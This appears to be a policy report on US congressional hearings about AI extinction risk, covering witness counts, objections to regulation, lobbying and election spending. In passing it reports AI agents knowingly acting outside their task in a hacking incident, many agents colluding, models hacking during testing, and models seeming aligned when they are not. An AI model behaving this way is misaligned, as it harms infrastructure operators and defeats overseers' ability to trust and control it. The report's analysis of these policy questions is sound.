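Kokotajlo's cut in computing power was the only proposal at the September hearing aimed directly at slowing the companies down. He said it would free computing power for safety research and useful products, and lower prices for customers. He gave no details of how the government would enforce it. An inspector would have to decide whether a given job counted as research, and the companies would have a strong incentive to call it something else. A percentage limit would also allow more computing power for research as companies expanded. If a company's total computing power grew fivefold, 10 per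 cent of the new total would equal half of the old total.

### Is the threat too speculative?

Several guests at the December 2023 forum thought the risk witnesses had too little evidence to justify strict rules. Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, made this objection most fully. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) called hypothetical threats from AI "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Haven wrote that the politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, and that nothing comparable existed for AI.

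This objection was reasonable in 2023, when MIRI's own statement conceded that existing systems were not dangerous in this way, but it is less convincing now. One of the scenarios Haven assigned to "thought experiments" was a powerful machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack and the attempt on a Mexican water utility, which a person made with AI's help, have since given policymakers real examples of the basic ability.

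The nuclear comparison also helps Haven less than it seems to. Nobody had seen a nuclear apocalypse either, so governments extrapolated from two ruined cities and many weapons tests. Risk witnesses are extrapolating too, though from much weaker evidence, since no AI has destroyed anything on that scale.

Haven's word "unfalsifiable" fits one part of the newer case better than it fits the old one. Kokotajlo quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam's prediction that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. If Selsam is right, good behaviour in tests should not reassure anyone, and it is hard to say what would. Kokotajlo's forecast of an even chance by the end of 2028 is also difficult to check, because it is compatible with either outcome. The trend behind it is easier to check, and the forecast would look much less plausible if Claude's share of Anthropic's research stopped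 growing for two years.

Ng, in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, tried to replace vague fear with a calculation. He imagined an AI that wipes out humanity within a century, and estimated a probability for each step:

- One of the world's best AI systems adopts a goal that involves killing everyone: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to spot it or raise the alarm: less than 1 in 100.
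- It gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. At that rate, he wrote, people should expect AI to cause extinction about once in a billion years.

Breaking the danger into steps is useful because it lets critics say which step they reject. But the result depends heavily on guessed probabilities. If each step is ten times more likely than Ng assumed, the result is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. He also considered only one route to disaster, and any others would add to the total. Ng said that the example was hypothetical and that some of its assumptions were debatable.

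Later events count most against his first two steps. Ng supported the first partly by saying advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and not cause harm. According to Kokotajlo, the Hugging Face agents knew they were acting outside their task and did so anyway. Ng's second step assumes that other AIs will act as guards, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack. Rival companies' systems might still have raised the alarm, but it would be unwise to count on one AI to report another.

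The investor Martin Casado's statement has held up worst. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he complained that people predicted the end of humanity with little or no data. He cited no data himself when he told senators that recent advances "have now solved" the problem of explaining an AI's conclusions. Hobbhahn's testimony about unreadable reasoning shows that they had not solved it.

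Omaar, of the think tank ITIF, doubted the predictions but did not ask Congress to ignore them. Because experts disagreed about AGI and policymakers could not tell who was right, Omaar proposed an institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests to recognise it and plan what to do if anyone built it. This is a sensible way to settle part of the argument, but Bourgon worries about what happens once such a system exists, and detecting it only then might be too late to address his concern.

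### Does it distract from harm that AI already does?

Haven also argued that speculative dangers "should not distract Congress" from the people AI was already hurting, for example through biased medical decisions, wrongful arrests and arbitrary cuts to benefits. Ng shared the concern, writing that congressional and White House leaders had limited time for AI and might spend it on the wrong problems. He worried that they would neglect risky products already on the market.

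The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, raised a different objection. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), she told the Senate Homeland Security Committee in November 2023 that several AI companies had cut the teams that worked on ethics and on the harms of existing products. Some of them had then adopted the label "AI safety" and sought public and charitable money to study the unknown risks of future models. She said the same industry's leaders warned that regulation would slow their efforts to protect everyone from what she called the "AI bogeyman". In her view, talk of extinction was helping companies avoid accountability.

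That is a complaint about companies, and MIRI would accept much of it. Vallor said firms follow the incentives that governments give them, and she blamed politicians for failing to regulate, comparing them to the owner of an unleashed dog that chased a child. Bourgon likewise wrote that companies had an almost irresistible financial incentive to keep building more capable models, and that their voluntary promises were not enough. The two would disagree about which harms are most urgent, but neither wanted to leave the industry to regulate itself.

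Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make the public less worried about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case.

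This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. It doesn't settle the matter for Congress, because even if people can worry about two things at once, time a committee spends on one subject is unavailable for another. The hearings themselves are mildly reassuring. In July 2023, most senators asked about other things even with three risk witnesses in front of them. Committees also still invite critics of the industry's present conduct. Sarah Myers West, for example, spoke in June 2026 about the industry's risks to the economy and the public (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). But such examples can't show which hearings committees would have held if the subject of extinction had never come up.

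The two camps' proposals also overlap. Haven wanted Congress to require rigorous testing, evaluation and reporting, and noted that researchers had learned what AI could contribute to chemical and biological weapons by testing it. Haven also wanted people to be able to refuse to use a system that failed its tests, and said this mattered to anyone worried about existential risk too. A test for racial bias will not reveal whether a model is deceiving its developers, so each danger needs its own tests. But an agency with the staff and legal power to inspect companies' models could run both kinds.

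### Whom would the rules serve?

Ng and Casado suspected that talk of extinction would lead to rules that benefited the largest companies. Ng wrote that big firms had an interest in exaggerating the danger because licences and expensive reporting would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Companies that give their models away would find such rules especially hard to meet. Casado warned that large, established companies would use a licensing system to gain an advantage over start-ups.

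Their concern applies even if everyone involved sincerely fears extinction. If every developer needs a licence and months of testing, a company with billions of dollars can pay for them more easily than a university laboratory can. Bourgon proposed matching the licensing power to the level of risk, which would spare most small developers but would not help a newcomer that wanted to compete at the frontier.

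Regulatory capture fits the record less well as an explanation for why people warn about extinction. By May 2025 Altman had dropped his request for a licensing agency. *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* reports that he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Competition was growing at the time, so if he had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, he would have had more reason to keep asking for them. Critics also suspected companies of opposite motives. Vallor thought they might be invoking extinction to avoid rules, while Ng and Casado suspected them of invoking it to obtain rules. Different companies may have done each, but the two theories can't both explain the same warning.

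Risk organisations have less to gain from shutting out start-ups because they don't sell AI models. Kokotajlo's proposal would have hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most. He also offered a way to tell a serious policy from a self-serving one. He said the heads of leading companies had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and if they meant it, progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow. An empty promise would fail this test, but a rule that slowed the leaders a little and their smaller rivals a lot would still pass.

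Ng also accused non-profits of having a financial reason to invent "phantoms" and then raise money to fight them. They certainly have an interest. Apollo Research, for example, was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when Hobbhahn asked Congress to make embedded evaluation compulsory. That interest is a reason to check their claims, but the logs of the Hugging Face attack are real even though METR raises money to study such things.

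### "We're not going to see China pause"

By September 2026, the objection senators pressed hardest was about China. In the exchange Liu reported, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She also wanted stronger safeguards, but not if that meant falling behind. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. According to Roll Call, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

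Ruben Gallego doubted that China would be so reckless. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media, and tightly controls the economy and society, would suddenly let rogue agents operate unchecked. He was right that the party has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can control. But a government that wants control does not necessarily slow AI development. It might forbid companies to release dangerous agents while pushing its own laboratories to build stronger ones. It might also wrongly believe it has a system under control, as OpenAI apparently did.

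Ernst and Peters identified a real drawback of acting alone, but they assumed that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will be able to use it. If Bourgon is right about alignment, the first to build it will not be able to control it, and America gains nothing by losing control before China does. If he is wrong, slowing down could give a rival government a large and lasting advantage for no good reason. The argument about China therefore depends mainly on how hard alignment is, which the senators did not settle and probably could not have.

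The witnesses of 2023 had tried to avoid the choice. Amodei said that protecting the chip supply would let America impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead. Bourgon wanted America and its allies to deny advanced chips, and the means of making them, to any country outside his coalition, so that members could pause without driving the work abroad. Both plans depend on export controls that smugglers already evade, and Bourgon's would also need China either to join or to remain unable to make good enough chips of its own.

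Ernst's objection applied more strongly to Kokotajlo's proposal, because cutting research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic would slow two American companies and no Chinese ones. Kokotajlo did not mention China in his opening statement.

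## How many seats go to risk organisations, companies and academics?

At Hawley's hearing in September 2026, a risk organisation and two evaluators held three of the five seats. This was unusual, as risk organisations had no witness at nine of the eleven AI hearings tallied below, while companies and their trade groups filled half of all the seats. The results are rather different when witnesses are grouped by what they argued instead of by employer.

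### The usual mix of witnesses

The best baseline is Ban and colleagues' database of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. To classify the witnesses, they compiled more than a million names of organisations from sources such as lobbying disclosures, records of political donors' employers and lists of federal agencies. They assigned each organisation or job to one of 18 types, matched witnesses to the list by computer and cleaned up the results by hand. About 3 per cent of the witnesses had no recorded affiliation. The rest divided as follows.

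| Type of witness | Share, 1960–2018 |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Non-profits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Ten smaller types, such as labour unions and individual citizens | 13.9% |

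Business groups, which the researchers define as corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups, make up about 17 per cent of witnesses, twice the share of think tanks and universities. The share from think tanks and universities has grown gradually over the decades. But Congress now hears only about a fifth as many witnesses as it did at the peak in the late 1970s, so a new organisation is competing for far fewer seats.

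A witness's affiliation gives some indication of how analytical their testimony will be. In one study of House transcripts, words that tend to accompany analysis made up a larger share of testimony from federal officials, think tanks and universities than from other witnesses. The differences were small. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used roughly 32 more of these words than an ordinary citizen did. The word counts also don't measure the quality of the analysis.

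The mix of witnesses depends less on which party controls the House than on whether the majority belongs to the president's party. A Democratic majority is associated with more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations, but the researchers found no effect on the share from think tanks and universities. When the majority is not from the president's party, the share of federal officials at legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about two points, from an average of 9.3 per cent.

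Democrats will take over the Senate in January 2027 under a Republican president. If the House pattern also holds in the Senate, researchers should get a larger share of witness seats. But with five witnesses per hearing, a gain of two percentage points is one extra seat in every ten hearings.

### Blumenthal's six hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the closest study of who testified about AI and what they said. It covers all six hearings in the "Oversight of AI" series that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings total 15 hours.

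Leach first listed every witness's affiliation, then picked out statements from the testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Leach was looking for ideas that industry witnesses used and senators then repeated, and found three.

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, and admitted that its current systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification.
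- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of NVIDIA told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, an image that Booker also used. Leach argues that this belief led Blumenthal to dismiss a pause as unrealistic, even though two of his own witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter calling for one.
- **American AI serves American values.** Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

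In Leach's view, these ideas made strict limits on AI look impossible or even un-American and drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

The cancer example fits this account well. The genie is a poor example, because Booker used the image in May 2023, four months before Dally testified. Coons also spoke in May, well before Gupta appeared. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, but they could just as easily have held them already. Altman's request that May for a licensing agency is hard to reconcile with an account in which industry argued only for light regulation.

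Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry. But the appendix lists 21 people, and no combination of whole hearings adds up to sixteen. A recount from the appendix gives several possible answers.

| Who counts as the technology industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People whom Leach labels only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
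| Also Marcus and Bengio, labelled as both academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
| Also Mitchell, Saunders and Toner, with present or past industry labels | 13 | 62% |
| Also Harris, who used to work at Meta | 14 | 67% |

The broader counts come close to Leach's proportion, but they group together people with opposed views. Marcus spent much of the May hearing criticising AI companies. Saunders had resigned from OpenAI, and Toner had sat on the board that dismissed its chief executive. If "industry" means people who spoke for a technology company at the time, the better figure is eight of 21. That was still the largest group, but far from overwhelming. Another three witnesses represented media businesses, which were in dispute with AI companies over the use of news articles.

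None of the 21 witnesses worked for a risk organisation, unless Russell's centre at Berkeley counts as one. Leach wasn't looking for risk witnesses, and they can be hard to spot in his themes. For example, he illustrates the benefits theme with Russell's estimate that general-purpose AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and reasonably points out that Russell gave the hearing no evidence for the figure. But Russell spent most of his time on the danger of losing control of such systems.

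Leach's study is more useful for its close reading than for measuring influence. Leach is the only author and describes no second coder, so there is no check on whether another reader would have grouped the statements the same way. Leach also took a critical position from the start, looking for framings that favoured industry, and gave examples of each without counting how often witnesses used them. All six hearings had the same chair, and a committee that had invited more union officials or military officers might have produced quite different themes.

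### One meeting, counted two ways

At the eighth Insight Forum, Schumer asked seventeen guests about doomsday. The forum is a good test of counting methods because its topic was so close to the purpose of risk organisations. Miller lists all the guests and their employers.

| Employer | Participants | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific), Kaplan (Anthropic), Mądry (OpenAI), Ng (AI Fund), Playter (Boston Dynamics) | 7 | 41% |
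| Universities | Bengio (Montreal), Cummings (Virginia), Russell (Berkeley), Titus (Southern California) | 4 | 24% |
| Policy institutes and other non-profits | Bell (Fidutam), Chang (CSET), Haven (Data & Society), Omaar (ITIF) | 4 | 24% |
| Unions | Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) | 1 | 6% |
| Risk organisations | Bourgon (MIRI) | 1 | 6% |

Even at a meeting about doomsday, companies and investors had seven places and risk organisations had one. If we count universities and think tanks together, as Ban and colleagues do, Chang, Haven and Omaar join the four academics, giving research seven places, the same number as business.

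Judged by their arguments, at least three of the seventeen witnesses (18 per cent) were risk witnesses: Bourgon, Bengio and Russell. That is three times the share who came from risk organisations. At least four others, Ng, Casado, Haven and Omaar, submitted statements that called such fears exaggerated, speculative or uncertain. On these minimum counts, sceptics outnumbered risk witnesses by four to three, which a count by employer would not show. Two of the sceptics were investors and two worked for research groups.

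The borderline cases can move either total a long way:

- Counting Russell under his research centre raises the risk organisations from one to two, or 12 per cent.
- Counting Anthropic as a safety organisation as well raises them to three, or 18 per cent.
- Bell argued that discrimination and disinformation could grow into existential risks. Including Bell would bring the risk witnesses to four, or 24 per cent.
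- Kaplan and Mądry worked for companies whose chief executives had signed the statement on extinction. Assuming that they agreed with their employers would bring the risk witnesses to six, or 35 per cent.

The assumption about Kaplan and Mądry is the weakest, since people don't always share their chief executive's opinions. Even without it, the answer ranges from 6 to 24 per cent for a single meeting with a complete guest list. Readers can learn very little from a percentage for a whole Congress unless it is published with the rules used for these cases.

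Ban and colleagues also measure how varied a panel is. They square each type's share of the witnesses, add the squares and subtract the total from 1, so a panel drawn entirely from one type scores 0. The four executives who spoke to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 score 0. Amodei, Bengio and Russell score 0.44 for July 2023, because one came from a company and two from universities, although all three warned about loss of control. The eighth forum scores about 0.6. The measure describes where witnesses work, but a high score doesn't mean that they disagreed.

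The nine forums had 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023). At least two of them, Tegmark and Bourgon, led risk organisations. By Miller's figures, labour unions had fifteen places. The last three forums, on copyright, doomsday and national security, had 57 guests. Bourgon was the only one from a risk organisation, and two were from CSET. Miller judged the national-security forum perhaps the least balanced of the series, because its guests came largely from technology and defence companies, with only two civil-liberties groups and one union.

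### The panels around "Rogue AI"

The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists METR and Apollo Research among the witnesses at Hawley's hearing. Counting these two evaluators as risk organisations raises that group's share of the seats from 20 to 60 per cent, a larger effect than any other classification choice has at this hearing.

Counting witnesses by what they argued is no easier. Kokotajlo qualifies as a risk witness and Hobbhahn probably does too, but Painter mostly reported what METR had observed, so a strict reader would leave him out.

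Other committees chose very different panels that autumn and winter. The table includes one hearing set for 10 December 2026.

| Hearing | Companies and trade groups | Universities | Other organisations | Evaluators | Risk organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September | Dragos | Georgetown | None | METR, Apollo Research | AI Futures Project |
| House Science subcommittee, 1 December | Generate:Biomedicines, Rhodium Scientific | University of California, Los Angeles | A11yVets | None | None |
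| House Homeland Security subcommittee, 10 December | Dragos, Armadin, Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition | None | AI Now Institute | None | None |

The House Science panel's makeup is explained by the hearing's subject, which the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) gives as how AI is improving American lives and advancing discovery. The best-known witness was the mathematician Terence Tao. There would be little reason to invite MIRI to such a hearing, or a drug designer to Hawley's.

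The Homeland Security panel is more revealing, because METR or Apollo could plausibly have testified on its subject. The hearing's title, as given in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*, refers to frontier AI and America's readiness for a major incident. Instead of a risk organisation, the subcommittee chose two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute that criticises the technology industry. Dragos will have had a seat at both this hearing and Hawley's. It is an obvious choice for a committee concerned with defending power stations and water utilities, since that is the company's business.

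Two House Oversight subcommittees also took up AI-related hacking on 2 December (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). One seat went to Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on emerging security problems in general. In his written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue that Congress needed to strengthen the country's institutions.

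Members at that hearing were interested in much the same events as Hawley. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules after models carried out hacks during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, likewise described members who thought existing law might be enough. A committee can evidently hold a hearing about misbehaving AI and treat it mainly as a question of cybersecurity and enforcement, which gives it less reason to seek out people who study loss of control.

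A House panel on 23 September is harder to classify. Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, calls it a hearing and reports that Ro Khanna led it. Khanna's party was in the minority, so this may have been an informal session like those Sanders held. One speaker, Miriam Vogel, runs EqualAI, a non-profit that promotes responsible use of AI. She described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. EqualAI is not a risk organisation, but her example would have suited Hawley's hearing a week later.

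### Eleven hearings together

The five hearings of 2023 and 2024 described earlier had eighteen witnesses. Leach's list adds eight, for a total of 26 at seven hearings. Four later hearings have complete witness lists: Senate Commerce in May 2025, the House committee on China in June 2025, "Rogue AI" and House Science on 1 December 2026. They had sixteen witnesses in total.

| Employer | 2023–24: seven hearings | 2025–26: four hearings |
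|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 13 (50%) | 8 (50%) |
| Former employees of AI companies, listed as such | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Universities | 6 (23%) | 2 (13%) |
| Policy institutes and other non-profits | 4 (15%) | 2 (13%) |
| State government | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Evaluators | 0 | 2 (13%) |
| Risk organisations | 0 | 2 (13%) |

Business had half the seats in both periods, about three times its share in the long-run data. Federal officials, who were a quarter of all witnesses from 1960 to 2018, had none. Committees use many hearings to question the agencies that run a policy, but no federal agency was in charge of AI. To learn what was happening in the field, Congress mostly had to ask the companies or people who studied them.

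Risk organisations went from no seats to two, or to four if evaluators are included. The number of witnesses who made these organisations' argument rose much less, if at all. Amodei, Bengio and Russell clearly qualify as risk witnesses in 2023–24, as do Beall and Kokotajlo in 2025–26. They made up 12 and 13 per cent of witnesses in the two periods respectively. A broader count adds Saunders and Toner to the earlier period and Clark, Hobbhahn and Painter to the later one, for a total of five in each, or 19 and 31 per cent.

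On the strict count, witnesses were about as likely to warn of losing control in 2023–24 as in 2025–26, but those who gave the warning had different kinds of employer. In 2023 one ran a company and two were professors, whereas both of the later witnesses represented risk organisations. These numbers are very small, and if one more witness in 2025–26 had given the warning, the strict share would have been 19 per cent instead of 13. Congress was mostly hearing a familiar argument from new people, though someone who counted only employers would conclude that the argument was new.

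These eleven hearings are not a random sample. Several are well known because a risk witness spoke at them, so the table almost certainly overstates the share of risk organisations. Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) covered 28 AI hearings in that year alone, while the table includes only four from 2023. If Congress held 28 hearings a year with four witnesses each, it would hear from more than 220 people in two years, and Beall and Kokotajlo would make up about 1 per cent of them. The true figure could be higher, because other risk organisations may have testified at hearings that are not in the table.

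Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a centre-left technology industry coalition, says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. It used an AI model to sort the topics lawmakers raised, but did not count witness seats. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and labour. The group also reported that Congress began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it looking at specific harms in particular sectors.

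That last finding deserves some caution, because it matches what part of the industry, including IBM, wanted. It may still be accurate, since Congress created no such agency. The difference between the parties helps explain how Beall got a hearing in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and he could speak about China.

Well-connected generalists get seats more easily. One analyst from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at AI hearings of three different House committees between 8 April and 5 June 2025. The hearings covered the Chinese company DeepSeek, state and European regulation, and the government's own use of AI. At the first two, the analyst urged Congress to hold back state AI laws, and at the third, to modernise federal systems faster.

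One person from one think tank had more seats in two months than risk organisations did in all four later hearings. This is probably partly because a specialist in general technology policy can speak on almost any AI topic a committee chooses, whereas MIRI has one main subject and a proposal that few chairs want to hear. The analyst's message also suited committees whose Republican leaders were worried about regulation. Ban and colleagues would put R Street in the same category as a university, so "research" seats include people promoting a particular policy.

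### How independent are the academics?

Legislators often turn to academics as a counterweight to companies. When Representative Ro Khanna invited 22 academics to a closed roundtable in February 2024, he said he wanted to bring "some objectivity" to the debate. The Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* found that 15 of the 22 had ties to large technology companies, which Khanna had not disclosed.

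The two-thirds figure uses a very broad definition of a tie. It covered anyone who had worked for or advised one of these companies, received research money from one, or had a link to an organisation that took money from the companies or their executives. Of the 15 people described as having ties, about eight had a fairly direct connection. Noah Feldman of Harvard, for example, consulted for Meta, and Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University had received a $690,000 grant from Microsoft. The other seven were connected only through an organisation. Counting only the direct connections reduces the share from 68 to 36 per cent.

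Some of the indirect ties are thin. The list includes Andrew Selbst of the University of California, Los Angeles, who once held a research post at Data & Society, which began with gifts from Microsoft. It also includes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, whose early funders included Google and Microsoft. The institute later stopped taking such money and became a prominent critic of the industry. By the same standard, Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society, would count as tied to Big Tech, although she told senators to focus on the harm companies' products were already doing.

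A tie is therefore weak evidence about what someone will argue. The Tech Transparency Project acknowledges that some of the academics had criticised the companies, and it does not claim that any of them repeated a company's position at the roundtable. Ajunwa replied that the Microsoft gift carried no obligations, and that academics should be free to use industry money for research that benefits the public. That is a fair defence of an individual grant, but a weaker answer to the worry that researchers who depend on such grants may, over time, avoid questions their funders dislike.

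Two of the 15 show how easily one person can fit several categories. Andrew Ng attended the eighth Insight Forum as the head of an investment firm, and two months later had a seat at Khanna's roundtable as a Stanford academic. A count of seats would record him once as an investor and once as an academic.

Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University body known for its research on existential risk. His seat could be counted under academia, Big Tech or risk organisations. Anderljung told the Tech Transparency Project that the centre takes no money from for-profit companies, and that the philanthropic organisations and individual donors it relies on have never influenced its research. The project looked only for links to technology companies and their executives, so it would not have noticed a donor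 whose main interest was existential risk.

The House's disclosure rules for witnesses did not apply to Khanna's private roundtable, and they would have revealed only some of these connections if they had. Ng's CV would normally show the years at Google, but a past research grant from Microsoft would not have to appear.

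## Who reaches lawmakers outside the hearing room?

Most private contact with legislators leaves no public record, but paid lobbying does. Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies report every quarter roughly how much they spent, who lobbied and which bills or subjects they raised. They do not have to name the legislators they met.

### Lobbyists

The table draws on *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), two analyses of these reports by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

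| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m | $6.0m | $13.1m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1m | $5.3m | $9.4m |
| Microsoft | $2.6m | $3.0m | $5.6m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $2.0m | $3.6m |
| NVIDIA | $1.3m | $1.3m | $2.6m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | $2.2m |

The six companies spent about $36 million on lobbying in six months. Between April and June they paid 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 of them and Meta had 86. Four years earlier, Anthropic, NVIDIA and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

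Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because it implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the previous quarter, whereas Issue One's numbers for them add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which companies usually include in their own totals.

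The totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta included a bill on children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The great majority represented companies. But the count includes people who lobbied on data centres and self-driving cars, and someone who raised AI in only one quarter of the year counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else.

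Risk organisations lobby on a far smaller scale. *Lobbying Report* (2026), an official disclosure from April, names six lobbyists who had approached both chambers about "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* describes the AI Policy Network's lobbying in nearly the same words, so the disclosure is very probably that group's. All six had worked in Congress. One was Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman until 2023. Another had been deputy chief of staff to Blumenthal, and a third had worked for Schumer. They lobbied on bills about chip smuggling, whistleblowers and AI model testing, and on federal money for alignment research.

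These people are well connected but cost little by Washington standards. Congress.wiki puts the network's payments to one lobbying firm at $130,000 over four filings. Meta spent that much on lobbying every two days in the second quarter of 2026. Encode AI, an advocacy group founded by students, reported $50,000 to the U.S. Senate for the second quarter of 2025. The Center for AI Safety has had a registered lobbying arm since September 2023.

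The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is linked to the foundation that has paid for much of the research on AI risk. According to Legis1, it appears in two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, though these may be the same $110,000 filed twice. Neither report lists AI as the subject. Even if a dozen risk organisations each spent $110,000 in a quarter, together they would have spent less than Anthropic did.

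### Election money

The two sides are much closer in election spending. Most of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker whose title is openly critical of the industry, compares the main networks up to June 2026.

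| Network | Aim | Known large donors | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Head off strict regulation, mainly through one federal law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50m); Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI ($25m) | $26.3m |
| Public First | Elect supporters of AI safety rules | Anthropic, its executives and its staff | $18.9m |
| Meta's own committees | Protect the company's interests | Meta | $1.9m |

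CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the two biggest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June, and said they had raised more than $200 million.

Adding up what every committee "spent" counts some of the money twice, because committees transfer money to their affiliates. For April to June, FEC (2026), the Federal Election Commission's copy of one Public First committee's report, lists $3.41 million received, $3.36 million spent and $493,550 left. Nearly all the spending was a transfer. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the committee passed $3.3 million to an affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and that Leading the Future gave $10 million to each of two affiliates of its own. A worse problem, according to the tracker Citation Needed, is that passing money between linked groups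 hides where it came from. Some of those groups are non-profits that do not have to name their donors.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is nearly true of lobbying if you exclude Anthropic, but wrong about elections.

The money did not reliably win races either. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, ran for a House seat in Manhattan. According to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), groups with ties to Anthropic put $10 million into helping him, while Leading the Future attacked him. He lost the Democratic primary. The result doesn't show how many voters thought about AI, since they had other reasons to choose between two Democratic state legislators, but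 Leading the Future could still call it a victory.

Shortly before the November election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cited a national poll in which fewer than one in 200 respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group who care intensely can still decide a close race, as has happened with gun laws. Candidates seem to have thought the subject worth some airtime. One campaign in Montana ran an advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

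### A dinner in 2023 and a lunch in 2026

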